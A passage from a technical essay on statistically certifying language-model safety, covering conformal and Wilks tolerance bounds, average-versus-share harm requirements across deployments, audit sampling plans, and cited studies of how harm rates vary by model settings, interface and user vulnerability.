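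Conformal prediction, a common way of attaching guarantees to machine-learning models, gives a prediction bound in its basic form. It replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that should contain the right one. In the "split" version, the developer sets aside calibration examples not used in training, scores how badly the model fits each one, and uses one of the highest scores as a threshold. For a new input, the set includes every possible answer that scores no worse than the threshold. If the new example and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the probability that the set misses the right answer is at most the level the developer chose.

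Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that this procedure also gives a tolerance guarantee, at a somewhat worse level. If the target error rate is $\epsilon$ and there are $n$ independent calibration examples, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the true error rate is at most

$$\epsilon + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 examples, a target of 5% and 95% confidence, this formula gives 8.9%. Vovk calls it somewhat crude and also gives an exact binomial version, which lowers the figure to 6.2%. A developer who wants 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5% has to use a stricter threshold, the 39th-highest calibration score instead of the 50th. This is the same rank as in the sample of 1,000 customers, because the threshold is a Wilks-type limit on the scores.

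A tolerance guarantee can also be converted into a guarantee about the next case. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, notes that a method with 95% content and 95% confidence must cover the next case with probability at least 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. That is the worst case over all such methods. A bound set at the largest of 59 calibration scores covers the next case with probability 98.3%.

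Some conformal methods do not allow this conversion. "Full" conformal prediction uses the same examples for training and calibration, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) cites a 2023 proof by Bian and Barber that nobody can establish the tolerance guarantee for it in general. An auditor who receives a conformal guarantee therefore needs to know which version the developer used. Both guarantees also average over kinds of input. In Vovk's example, a predictor with a 5% error rate could be wrong for 10% of men and no women. Calibrating each group separately corrects this if every group has enough examples.

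Conformal methods count all errors equally, though some do more damage than others. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021), which cites Wilks's 1941 paper, allows the loss to vary with the severity of the error and bounds the average loss with a stated confidence. Hulsman shows that when the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, this method and the tolerance version of split conformal prediction produce identical sets.

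With graded losses, a bound on the average and a bound on a quantile can give very different pictures. A quantile bound is a tolerance bound on the losses of individual responses. By Wilks's formula, the largest loss in 59 random responses is a 95% confidence limit for the loss that 95% of responses do not exceed. The following three models all have an average loss of 3:

| Model | Losses | Average | 95th percentile |
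| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 on every response | 3 | 3 |
| B | 30 on 10% of responses | 3 | 30 |
| C | 100 on 3% of responses | 3 | 0 |

A and B look similar on average but differ at the 95th percentile. C looks harmless at the 95th percentile, although it has the worst individual responses. A regulator worried about rare and severe harm would need a content above 97% for the quantile to reflect C's failures.

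### The repeatability objection

Nuclear safety analysts have long used tolerance bounds, and their usual standard is 95% content with 95% confidence. An analyst runs a computer model of a reactor 59 times with randomly varied inputs and compares the largest output with a technical limit. Pál and Makai object that this procedure isn't repeatable. If a second analyst makes another 59 runs, the new maximum has a 50% chance of exceeding the old one.

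Both maxima are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, so by symmetry each is equally likely to be the larger. For the same reason, if analysts repeat the procedure $m$ more times, the number of repetitions whose maximum exceeds the first is equally likely to be any number from 0 to $m$. An authority that checks an operator's analysis may therefore find a smaller safety margin than the operator reported, even if neither made a mistake.

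Pál and Makai drew a sample of 59 values from their lognormal distribution, then 1,000 more samples of the same size, to show how much the maximum can vary between samples. The first sample's maximum was about 45. The maxima of the later samples ranged from 22 to 132, and 234 of them exceeded the first.

The method still worked as guaranteed in this experiment. The true 95th percentile of the distribution is 27.7, and about 940 of the 1,000 maxima exceeded it, close to the expected 952. The guarantee covers how often the maximum is high enough, but does not cover whether two maxima agree.

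The figure of one-half is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Pál and Makai acknowledge that it holds for any random variable with a continuous distribution, so a second, equally good estimate of an average would also exceed the first half the time. The weakness of the 59-run method is that its bound varies widely between repetitions, and larger samples reduce this variation. For this distribution, the maximum of 59 runs lies between about 26 and 65 in 95% of repetitions. With 1,000 runs, the bound is the 39th-largest value, and the corresponding range is about 27 to 32.

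A wide spread also gives an applicant a reason to repeat the analysis and submit the lowest result. If the applicant completes ten sets of 59 runs, there is a 39% chance that the maximum of at least one set falls below the true 95th percentile. A rule that accepts the maximum of 59 runs therefore has to prevent selective reporting.

As an alternative, Pál and Makai propose a sign test. The analyst counts the runs that stay within the technical limit and computes a lower confidence bound on the probability that a run stays within it. This is the Clopper-Pearson method applied to safe runs instead of harmful ones. For 95% safety with 95% confidence, at least 99 of 100 runs have to stay within the limit. Pál and Makai concede that the test's real confidence is erratic and can be much higher than the stated level. This problem affects all exact binomial bounds because the counts are whole numbers.

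The sign test doesn't make a 59-run decision more repeatable, because it passes and fails the same devices as comparing the largest output with the limit. The largest of 59 outputs is within the limit exactly when all 59 are. If 1% of a device's possible states exceed the limit, the device comfortably meets the 95% requirement but passes only 55% of the time, and two independent analyses disagree 49% of the time. The sign test also removes the volatile maximum from the report, so readers can no longer see how close the runs came to the limit.

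Permitting some violations in a longer test helps. With 181 runs and four permitted violations, the chance of false approval is still at most 5%, but the same device passes 96% of the time and two analyses disagree 7% of the time. An analyst can get the same improvement from a tolerance bound by comparing the fifth-largest of 181 outputs with the limit.

The sign test has a clearer advantage when a device has several outputs, because the analyst can count a run as safe only if every output is within its limit. In one of Pál and Makai's simulations, two correlated outputs each broke their limit once in 100 runs, in different runs. Each output on its own is safe with probability at least 95.3%, which meets the 95% requirement, but the bound for both being safe in the same run is 93.8%, which is too low. An auditor who tested a language model for help with crime and for encouragement of self-harm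 could make the same mistake by certifying each result separately. Tolerance methods for several outputs also exist, and *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* recommends both approaches.

For their last argument, Pál and Makai imagine a device with 2,500 equally likely states, 25 of which break the limit, three of them severely. In 100 trials of the 59-run method, 55 found no violation, and Pál and Makai call the resulting verdict of "safe" false. But that verdict means only that at least 95% of states are safe, and in this device 99% are. They also write that 95% confidence means that when there are many unsafe states, one in 20 will on average remain undetected. Neither the 95% confidence nor the 95% share of safe states means that. Fifty-nine runs can visit at most 59 of the 2,500 states, so if there were many unsafe states, most of them would go undetected.

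The example does show that 95% content is a poor choice when the danger lies in 1% of states. When Pál and Makai increased the sample to 458 runs, only 1 of 100 trials found no violation, but 56 missed all three severe states. A 95% chance of hitting at least one of those three would take 2,495 random runs, about as many as the device has states.

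## When the two claims are the same and when they conflict

When harm is a yes-or-no matter and the auditor counts it per interaction, a confidence bound and a tolerance bound support the same claim. That is why the number 299 has come up twice, as the length of a zero-failure plan for a norm of 1% and as the sample size that Wilks's formula requires for 99% content.

To see why, score each interaction 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If the harm rate is $p$, the share of harmless interactions is $1-p$, and

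$$1-p \ge 0.99 \iff p \le 0.01.$$

"At least 99% of interactions are harmless, with 95% confidence" means the same as "the 95% upper confidence bound on the harm rate is 1%".

The sample sizes agree as well. Wilks's formula requires $c^n \le \alpha$, and substituting $c = 1-p_0$ for the content gives $(1-p_0)^n \le \alpha$, the condition for a zero-failure plan. The decisions also agree, because Wilks's limit is the largest score in the sample, which is 0 exactly when the test is clean, and a limit of 0 certifies that at least a share $c$ of interactions are harmless.

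The two claims also match when the auditor permits some harm. The second-largest score is 0 exactly when at most one interaction is harmful. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* lists 473 runs for a limit set at the second-largest value, with 99% content and 95% confidence, and a plan that permits one failure at a norm of 1% also takes 473 trials. When harm is scored as yes or no, both certificates require the same test, so a regulator would not need to ask for both.

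### A tolerance bound is a confidence bound on a quantile

The equivalence is a special case of a more general one. Wilks's argument relied on the lowest value that at least a share $c$ of the population does not exceed. Statisticians call this value the $c$-quantile, $Q_c$; with $c$ at 95% it is the 95th percentile. If $F(U)$ is again the share of the population at or below a limit $U$, then

$$F(U) \ge c \iff U \ge Q_c.$$

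If $U$ is at or above $Q_c$, it covers everything that $Q_c$ covers, which is at least a share $c$. Conversely, if $U$ covers at least a share $c$, it can't be below $Q_c$, because $Q_c$ is the lowest value that covers that share. The two conditions therefore hold for the same samples and have the same probability. *Bayesian tolerance regions with an application to linear mixed models* (2022) states that a one-sided limit is a tolerance bound if and only if it is a confidence bound on the corresponding quantile.

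So a tolerance bound is a kind of confidence bound. The two certificates in the running example differ in whether they bound an average or a quantile.

Any valid method of bounding a quantile therefore also produces a tolerance bound. Pourmohamad, Richardson and Sansó (2026), in *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals*, use this to look for tighter bounds than Wilks's. They estimate the quantile with an asymmetric penalty, which for the 95th percentile is 19 times as large for guessing too low as for guessing too high by the same amount. They then resample the data to calibrate how conservative the bound should be. In their simulations, the intervals were often shorter than those of the standard methods. But the calibration treats the sample's percentiles as the true ones, so its confidence level is approximate, whereas Wilks's formula guarantees its level for any distribution.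 They also point out that the equivalence covers only one-sided limits. A two-sided interval can contain 95% of a population in many ways, so it doesn't correspond to a single quantile. This doesn't affect safety certificates, because harm needs only an upper limit.

An auditor can also fix the limit and bound the share that exceeds it, as Pál and Makai's sign test does. Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*, treat this as equivalent to bounding a quantile. They work on the dismantling of nuclear facilities, where regulations set a contamination threshold for each category of waste and engineers need to know how much material exceeds it. In the running example, these three statements are equivalent:

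- At least 95% of deployments have a harm rate of at most 0.2%.
- The 95th percentile of the deployments' harm rates is at most 0.2%.
- At most 5% of deployments have a harm rate above 0.2%.

The last of these is a yes-or-no claim in which each deployment is one trial and the bad event is a harm rate above 0.2%. If the auditor could measure each customer's rate exactly, a zero-failure plan with 59 customers would test it. In practice, auditors have to estimate those rates from samples of responses, which makes the test considerably longer.

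### What separates an average from a share

If each interaction is scored 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, the average score is the harm rate $p$, and the 99th percentile is 0 if $p$ is at most 1% and 1 otherwise, so $p$ determines both. If harm is scored by degree, populations with the same average can have different percentiles.

The two claims can conflict when responses vary in severity, as with the three models that all had an average loss of 3 but 95th percentiles of 3, 30 and 0. An auditor can restore the equivalence by choosing a severity above which a response counts as harmful, but the result then depends on that choice. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) drew 100 responses to each of 90 safety-test prompts and had another model label them. The models tested included Google's Gemma 3N E4B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B,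 both small models with downloadable weights.

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Also, no explicit refusal of a harmful request | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| Also, gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

Gemma does worse under every definition, but a norm of 5% would pass GPT-OSS under the first two and fail it under the third.

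Averages and shares also lead to different conclusions when deployments have different harm rates. Some of the differences come from settings that customers control, such as temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its words. Broadwater found that GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate, on the broadest definition, fell from about 8% to about 3% as the temperature rose from 0 to 0.8. The rates for the other three models in the study changed little. The product around the model can affect the rate more. The gap that *Not the Same Protector* found between Claude's API and its consumer interface also appeared for Google's Gemini, where the 95% interval for the same behaviour was 0 to 11% through the API and 79 to 98% in one consumer-interface setting. For another behaviour, Claude's gap was in the opposite direction, so an auditor can't assume that one kind of access is always the worst case.

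### Three fleets

Suppose a regulator is considering two requirements for the 4,000 deployments. The average requirement is a harm rate of at most 0.1% over all traffic. The share requirement is that at least 95% of deployments have a harm rate of at most 0.2%. The table shows whether each of three possible fleets meets these requirements, using exact rates so that there is no sampling error.

| Fleet | Harm rates | Average | Share at or below 0.2% | Average requirement | Share requirement |
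| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | All at 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% | Pass | Pass |
| Concentrated | 98% at 0.05%, 2% at 5% | 0.149% | 98% | Fail | Pass |
| Spread | 90% at 0.05%, 10% at 0.4% | 0.085% | 90% | Pass | Fail |

In the concentrated fleet, 80 customers have a harm rate fifty times the regulator's norm and produce two-thirds of all the harm. The share requirement permits this because those customers fall within the 5% it exempts. In the spread fleet, 400 customers have a harm rate four times the norm. The average requirement permits this because the other 3,600 have rates low enough to offset theirs.

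More data wouldn't resolve the disagreement, since the rates in the table are already exact. An auditor also can't detect it by counting harmful responses in the pooled traffic. If each response comes from a randomly chosen customer, its probability of being harmful is the fleet's average rate, however much the rates vary between customers. The count therefore has the same binomial distribution for the concentrated fleet as for a fleet in which every customer has a rate of 0.149%, and both would pass the 2,995-trial test 1.1% of the time. The spread fleet would pass 7.8% of the time, slightly more often than the uniform fleet's 5%, even though the spread fleet fails the share requirement and the uniform fleet meets it.

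The verdict on the average requirement also depends on how much traffic each customer sends. Suppose each of the 80 bad customers in the concentrated fleet sends a tenth as much traffic as a typical customer. The average over all responses drops to 0.06%, so the fleet now passes the average requirement. Its result on the share requirement is unchanged, because that requirement counts customers rather than responses.

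### What an average implies about shares

An average does put some limit on how many deployments can be bad. If a share $s$ of deployments have a harm rate of at least $t$, they alone contribute at least $s \times t$ to the average, and since no harm rate is negative, the other deployments can't cancel any of it. This gives Markov's inequality. For a deployment chosen at random, with harm rate $R$,

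$$\Pr(R \ge t) \le \frac{\text{average of } R}{t}.$$

If the average harm rate is 0.1%, at most 10% of deployments can have a rate of 1% or more, and at most 5% can have a rate of 2% or more. The opening example used the 2% figure to derive its second certificate from its first. The average alone cannot give tighter limits, because a fleet with 10% of its deployments at exactly 1% and the rest at zero has an average of 0.1%.

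An auditor can therefore support the share requirement without sampling each customer separately. To guarantee that at most 5% of deployments exceed 0.2%, the average harm rate has to be at most 5% of 0.2%, or 1 in 10,000. Testing for that limit takes 29,956 responses with none harmful, ten times as many as testing for 1 in 1,000. This method only works for models with harm rates far below what the share requirement allows. The uniform fleet would almost certainly fail, even though no customer's rate is above 0.1%, because it would produce about 30 harmful responses in the test.

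Knowing how much the rates vary helps. Blatman and colleagues use a version of Chebyshev's inequality. If the rates have standard deviation $\sigma$, the share of deployments at least $t$ above the average is at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + t^2/\sigma^2}.$$

If the harm rate's average and standard deviation are both 0.1%, at most 1.2% of deployments can have a harm rate of 1% or more, compared with 10% under Markov's inequality. Another inequality in the paper lowers the 1.2% to 0.5% if the distribution has a single peak, but it doesn't apply to fleets like the concentrated and spread ones, which have two.

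But the auditor has to estimate the standard deviation, and Blatman and colleagues warn that putting sample estimates into these formulas can make the result too optimistic. They suggest resampling the data many times and taking a cautious value from the results. This wouldn't protect an auditor who sampled 20 customers from the concentrated fleet and missed all 80 bad customers, which happens 67% of the time. Every measured rate would then be 0.05%, so resampling would show no variation.

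### What a share implies about the average

In the other direction, a share claim says very little. If at least a share $c$ of deployments are at or below a limit $L$, and no deployment is above a cap $M$, then the average is at most

$$cL + (1-c)M.$$

Without a cap, $M$ is 100%, so the share requirement allows an average of up to 0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.19%, which is 52 times the average requirement. Raising the content to 99% doesn't help much, because the average could still be nearly 1.2%.

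A cap on the harm rate of the worst deployments would help far more. If 95% of deployments are at or below 0.05% and none is above 1.05%, the average can't exceed 0.1%. Sampling customers can't establish such a cap, because a sample may miss the worst deployment. The cap would have to come from another source, such as a developer who monitors every deployment and suspends those with too much harm.

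### How many harms in the next million uses

The expected number of harms, which neither requirement specifies, is the number of uses multiplied by the average harm rate. Broadwater uses this calculation to convert test results into incidents per 100,000 queries. A million responses from a model exactly at the norm of 0.1% will contain about 1,000 harmful ones. The expected number is 1,490 for the concentrated fleet and 850 for the spread fleet, so the concentrated fleet produces more harm even though it passes the share requirement and the spread fleet fails it.

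Even a low harm rate produces many harmful responses when a model is used heavily. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that people query language models billions of times a day. Over a billion uses, a harm rate of 0.1% means a million harmful responses, and a rate of 1 in a million means a thousand. The paper also found queries for which harmful outputs appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. If a million users each sent such a query once, and its harm rate was 1 in 10,000, they would receive about 100 harmful answers.

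Broadwater says the multiplication assumes that uses are independent. The expected number of harms doesn't require that assumption, because averages add up whether or not the events are related. Dependence changes how much the actual number varies. If a working attack spreads among users, most weeks may have few harms and one week may have thousands. A more serious limit on Broadwater's own figures is that the prompts came from a safety benchmark, so the rate of 7,821 failures per 100,000 queries for GPT-OSS-20B can't be used to predict the failure rate in ordinary traffic.

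An auditor who doesn't know the harm rate can still put a prediction bound on the number of future harms. *Constructing Prediction Intervals Using the Likelihood Ratio Statistic* (2021) describes a method that Thatcher published in 1964, which gets around the unknown rate. Suppose that $y$ harms occur in total over $n$ test trials and $m$ future uses. If all the trials are independent and share one harm rate, those harms are equally likely to fall anywhere among the $n+m$, whatever that rate is. The chance that all of them fall in the future uses, leaving the test clean, is approximately

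$$\left(\frac{m}{n+m}\right)^y.$$

The 95% bound is the largest $y$ for which this chance is above 5%. After 2,995 clean trials, the bound for the next million uses is 1,001 harms. So this test, which certifies a harm rate below 1 in 1,000, is compatible with about a thousand harms in the first million uses.

*Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals* (2020) shows that projecting the observed rate forward as if it were exact fails unless the future sample is small compared with the test. A widely used model usually has many more future uses than test trials. After a test with no harms, this method would predict no harm at all. If a test finds 3 harms in 3,000 trials, the observed rate is 0.1%, and treating it as exact puts the 95% bound for the next million uses at about 1,050 harms. Allowing for the uncertainty in the rate raises the bound to about 2,600.

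The bound also depends on the method. The paper describes a Bayesian alternative to Thatcher's method that uses the Jeffreys prior, a standard default that gives extra weight to rates near zero. After 2,995 clean trials, the Bayesian bound is about 640 harms, compared with 1,001 for Thatcher's. Thatcher's bound is the safer choice for a certificate because it is too low at most 5% of the time, whatever the true harm rate.

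Like the prediction bound for the next customer, this bound is reliable only on average over repeated tests. *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) distinguishes this average reliability from the probability that a bound holds given the data already collected. A model with a true rate of 0.2% passes the clean test only 0.25% of the time. If it passes, its next million uses will contain about 2,000 harms, so the bound of 1,001 will almost certainly fail. The same bound will almost certainly hold for a model with a true rate of 0.05%.

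A promise of no harm in the next million uses would take far more testing. For a 95% prediction bound of zero, $m/(n+m)$ has to be at most 5%, which requires 19 million trials without harm. If the auditor instead wants 95% confidence that the next million uses have at least a 95% chance of being free of harm, the test needs 58.4 million such trials. Apart from rounding, these numbers are a million times the 19 and 59 from the sampling of customers, because a million uses can be treated as one trial.

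*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem query by query, using each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. It defines the "behavior frequency" as the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, and the "aggregate risk" as the probability of at least one bad response when each of $n$ queries gets one response. The behavior frequency is a share claim, while for a given number of randomly drawn queries the overall chance of at least one bad response depends only on the average elicitation probability. If every query has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the behavior frequency at a threshold of 1% is zero. Yet a million queries will produce about ten bad responses, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%.

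To avoid testing at the scale of deployment, Jones and colleagues measure the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test and extrapolate how they rise with the number of queries. A Wilks-type bound on the elicitation probability exceeded by only 1 query in 100,000 would require 299,572 queries. Their method uses between 100 and 1,000 to forecast the worst query among as many as 90,000. In their tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, it underestimated the worst query's elicitation probability 34% of the time. Such forecasts may be good enough to warn a developer about a coming problem, but a bound certified with 95% confidence can be too low at most 5% of the time.

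## Certifying a share of deployments from samples

An auditor has to estimate a deployment's harm rate from the number of harmful responses in a sample of its interactions. To certify a share of deployments, the auditor therefore needs to sample deployments at random, then sample interactions at random within each. An auditor who samples too few deployments may miss the bad ones, and a bad deployment can appear safe if too few of its interactions are sampled.

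### Why observed rates can't stand in for true rates

Wilks's formula, which takes the largest of 59 sampled values as the limit for 95% of the population, requires exact values. Suppose the auditor instead estimates each of 59 customers' harm rates from 100 responses and finds no harm. The largest observed rate is zero, so an auditor using the formula would certify, with 95% confidence, that at least 95% of deployments have a harm rate of zero. But if every customer's true rate were 1 in 10,000, no deployment would have a rate of zero, and the auditor would still find no harm 55% of the time.

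Sampling noise can also mislead in the other direction, by making a fleet whose customers all have the same true rate appear to contain a group of high-rate customers. If every customer's true rate is 0.1%, about 9.5% of them will produce at least one harmful response in 100, an observed rate of 1% or more.

Reading more responses from one customer tightens the bound on that customer's harm rate but does little to certify the other deployments. If the auditor reads 10,000 responses from one customer and none is harmful, the 95% upper bound on that customer's harm rate is 0.03%. But the auditor has still sampled only one of the 4,000 customers in the running example. If 5% of deployments were bad, a single random draw would miss them 95% of the time, so the auditor can claim with only 5% confidence that at least 95% of deployments are not bad. Reaching 95% confidence without assuming how harm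 rates are distributed still takes at least Wilks's 59 deployments, however many interactions the auditor reads from each.

### Testing "at most 5% of deployments exceed 1%"

Suppose the regulator requires 95% confidence that at most 5% of deployments have a harm rate above 1%. The auditor draws $m$ deployments, reads $n$ interactions from each, and certifies only if each set of $n$ contains at most $k$ harmful interactions.

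The plan has to limit false approval for every fleet that breaches the requirement. The hardest such fleet to catch has just over 5% of its deployments just over 1%, and no harm anywhere else, since any harm in the other deployments would only make the fleet more likely to fail. Let $F(k; n, 0.01)$ be the binomial probability that a deployment with a 1% harm rate produces at most $k$ harms in $n$ interactions. One randomly drawn deployment from the worst fleet then passes with probability $0.95 + 0.05\,F(k; n, 0.01)$, and the plan is valid if

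$$\big[0.95 + 0.05\,F(k; n, 0.01)\big]^m \le 0.05.$$

If the plan allows no harm in the sample and takes one interaction from each deployment, the bracket is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.9995, and the auditor needs 5,990 deployments. With 299 interactions from each, a deployment with a 1% harm rate has a 4.95% chance of showing no harm. The bracket is then 0.9525, and the auditor needs 62 deployments. This is three more than Wilks's 59 because the auditor has to allow for bad deployments that show no harm in the sample.

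Both plans are useless in practice because they would almost always reject a model with a harm rate of 0.1% in every deployment, a tenth of what the regulator allows. This model would get through the first plan's 5,990 interactions without harm only 0.25% of the time. In the second plan's 18,538 interactions, it would produce about 19 harmful responses on average, and its chance of producing none is about 1 in 110 million.

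Allowing a few harms in each deployment solves this. The auditor can draw 61 deployments, read 1,000 interactions from each, and certify if no deployment has more than four harms. A deployment with a 1% harm rate averages ten harms and has four or fewer only 2.9% of the time, so the worst fleet passes with probability 4.8%. A deployment with a 0.1% harm rate averages one harm and has four or fewer 99.6% of the time, so 61 such deployments all pass 80% of the time.

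| Deployments | Interactions from each | Harms allowed in each | Total interactions | Passes if all are at 0.1% | Passes if all are at 0.2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,990 | 1 | 0 | 5,990 | 0.25% | under 0.01% |
| 62 | 299 | 0 | 18,538 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 61 | 1,000 | 4 | 61,000 | 80% | 4% |
| 61 | 2,000 | 12 | 122,000 | over 99.9% | 98% |

*Every plan limits false approval to 5%.*

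The last two rows use the same number of deployments. A model with a harm rate of 0.2% in every deployment, a fifth of the maximum allowed, nearly always fails the 1,000-interaction plan because at least one of the 61 deployments is likely to show more than four harms by chance. Doubling the interactions per deployment raises its chance of passing from 4% to 98%. An auditor who can't run that many interactions could instead allow one deployment to exceed four harms. This plan needs 96 deployments with 1,000 interactions each, and it raises the chance of passing from 80% to 95% for a model at 0.1%, but leaves it at about 4% for a model at 0.2%.

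All these figures assume that the auditor draws deployments with equal probability from a complete list, then draws interactions at random from each deployment's own traffic. They also assume that harms within a deployment are independent and that each deployment's harm rate stays fixed during the test. If the developer picks the 61 customers, or only willing customers take part, the 5% limit on false approval no longer holds. Broadwater warns that repeated outputs from one service may be correlated because of shared model state or the way the provider's servers handle requests, and that uncertainty estimates that ignore this may be too optimistic.

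### Why one interaction per deployment can't settle it

It might seem that the first plan could also be rescued by allowing some harms. It can't, because one interaction per deployment, like a sample of pooled traffic, carries information only about the average harm rate. Compare two fleets:

- In the even fleet, all 4,000 customers have a harm rate of 0.1%.
- In the split fleet, 320 customers have a rate of 1.25% and the other 3,680 have a rate of zero.

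Both fleets have an average harm rate of 0.1%, but the even fleet meets the requirement and the split fleet breaches it, because 8% of the split fleet's deployments have harm rates above 1%. Because the averages are equal, a test with one interaction per customer that passes the split fleet at most 5% of the time must also pass the even fleet at most 5% of the time.

Sampling two interactions per customer provides slightly more information. The chance that both are harmful is the average of the squared harm rate, which is 1 in a million for the even fleet and 1 in 80,000 for the split fleet. This difference distinguishes the fleets in principle, but an auditor would need about 240,000 customers like the split fleet's for a 95% chance of seeing one such pair, and the fleet has only 4,000. In general, sampling $t$ interactions per customer provides information only about the averages of the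 first $t$ powers of the harm rate, called its first $t$ moments.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) measures the error in an estimated distribution of rates, in effect by sorting the true and estimated rates and averaging the differences. Using the raw observed rates gives an error of order $1/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ is the number of interactions per deployment. The paper's method, which estimates the distribution's moments and then finds a distribution to match, reduces this to order $1/t$ when there are enough deployments. No method can guarantee an error below $1/(4t)$ for every possible population, even with unlimited deployments. This lower bound is one percentage point at 25 interactions per deployment, as large as the regulator's limit, and 0.025 points at 1,000. It applies to the worst population with rates anywhere between 0 and 100%, so a fleet whose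 rates are all close to zero may be easier to estimate.

### Estimating the spread with a model

An auditor can use far fewer interactions by assuming a shape for the distribution of harm rates. In a hierarchical model, each deployment's rate is drawn from a common distribution, and the number of harms observed in that deployment is a binomial draw given its rate. The common distribution is usually a beta distribution, whose parameters $a$ and $b$ set its average and spread, and the resulting model is called beta-binomial. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) traces the problem of estimating a distribution of rates from limited observations of each one to Frederic Lord's work on psychological testing in the 1960s, where many people each answered a limited number of questions.

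Tian and colleagues give an example of why pooling helps. Someone flips each of many coins twice, and the four possible results turn up equally often. A quarter of the coins look as if they always land heads when judged only by their own two flips. But the pooled results show that nearly all the coins are fair, because real variation between them would have produced more double heads and double tails.

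Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, measured the saving on reasoning benchmarks. They had 80 recorded attempts per question for 104 combinations of model and benchmark, and tried to predict performance over 60 attempts from five. One target was the probability that all 60 attempts at a question succeed. The naive method assumes that a model that answers a question correctly five times out of five will always get it right, which is the same mistake as treating a customer with a clean sample as harmless. They instead fitted a mixture of beta distributions to all the questions together. On a set of 3,600 science questions, this cut the average error over two such measures from 13.65 percentage points to 1.42. On mathematics sets with 30 to 53 questions, the error fell from 13–15 points to 5–7. Direct estimates were better once they used as many attempts as the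 number being predicted.

They also applied the model to settings that resemble deployments, treating each prompt template as a unit with its own success rate. With 300 observed answers on one benchmark, the estimated distribution of scores across templates was off by 3.68 points on average, compared with 8.53 for a comparable method. That improvement is useful for a benchmark, but the remaining error is more than three times a 1% harm limit. Errors should be smaller when all the rates are near zero, though the experiments didn't test this.

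Suppose the auditor knows that harm rates follow a beta distribution with $a = 1$, which falls smoothly from a peak at zero. The share of deployments above 1% is then $0.99^b$, which meets the regulator's limit of 5% exactly when the average harm rate is at most 0.334%. The auditor therefore only has to test the average. Sampling one interaction from each of 2,740 customers and allowing at most four harms limits the chance of false approval to 5%, and gives a model whose harm rate is 0.1% in every deployment an 86% chance of passing. The plan without assumptions needs 61,000 interactions, more than twenty times as many.

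The split fleet also passes this test 86% of the time, although 8% of its deployments are above the limit. With one interaction per customer, the auditor can't distinguish it from the even fleet. The plan with 61 deployments and 1,000 interactions each would pass the split fleet 0.6% of the time. *Minimax Rates for Learning Smooth Populations of Parameters* (2026) states more generally that, with a fixed number of trials per unit, different distributions of rates can produce exactly the same distribution of observed data.

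More interactions per customer let the auditor check the shape, but a smooth curve fitted to most deployments can still be badly wrong about a few. Suppose the auditor fits a beta distribution with $a = 1$ and $b = 999$, which has an average of 0.1%, to a sample that happened to contain no bad customers. A new customer then has 5 harmful responses in 100. The model combines the two sources and estimates that customer's harm rate as

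$$\frac{a + 5}{a + b + 100} = \frac{6}{1{,}100} \approx 0.55\%.$$

The model also gives a 96% probability that this customer's harm rate is below 1%. If the fleet contains a small group of customers with a rate of 5%, this customer is very probably one of them, and the model's estimate gives the evidence too little weight.

A mixture of several beta distributions can in principle represent such a group. Tironi and colleagues chose the number of components with a criterion that penalises complexity, though they note that it may not be the best one. With five attempts per question, it selected a single component every time on the largest benchmark. That worked well for their purpose, but in a safety audit the same penalty could hide a small group of bad deployments until the auditor had a lot of data on them. The model is therefore good for planning an audit or deciding which customers to examine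 next, but a certificate based on it is only as reliable as the assumed tail.

### How harm varies between users and deployments

Whether a smooth tail is plausible depends on why some deployments are more harmful than others. If the causes are distinct, such as a particular kind of user or product design, harm rates may fall into separate groups, as in the split fleet. The following studies identify several causes, but they can't supply the missing distribution because none of them sampled a provider's deployments at random.

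One way deployments differ is in who uses them. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 48 questions about health and personal finance, derived from Reddit posts and containing no personal details. Professionals in the two fields wrote profiles of hypothetical users with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, illness and isolation. Another model then scored the safety of each response from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without a profile and once for each user profile.

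| Model and topic | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, finance | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, finance | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, finance | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| GPT-5, health | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, health | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, health | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

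The responses were the same in every column. In one case the question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan, and the answer recommended weekly weighing and a calorie deficit. That is ordinary advice for most people, but the profile described a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia. Adding five personal details to the prompt raised scores for highly vulnerable users from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score without a profile.

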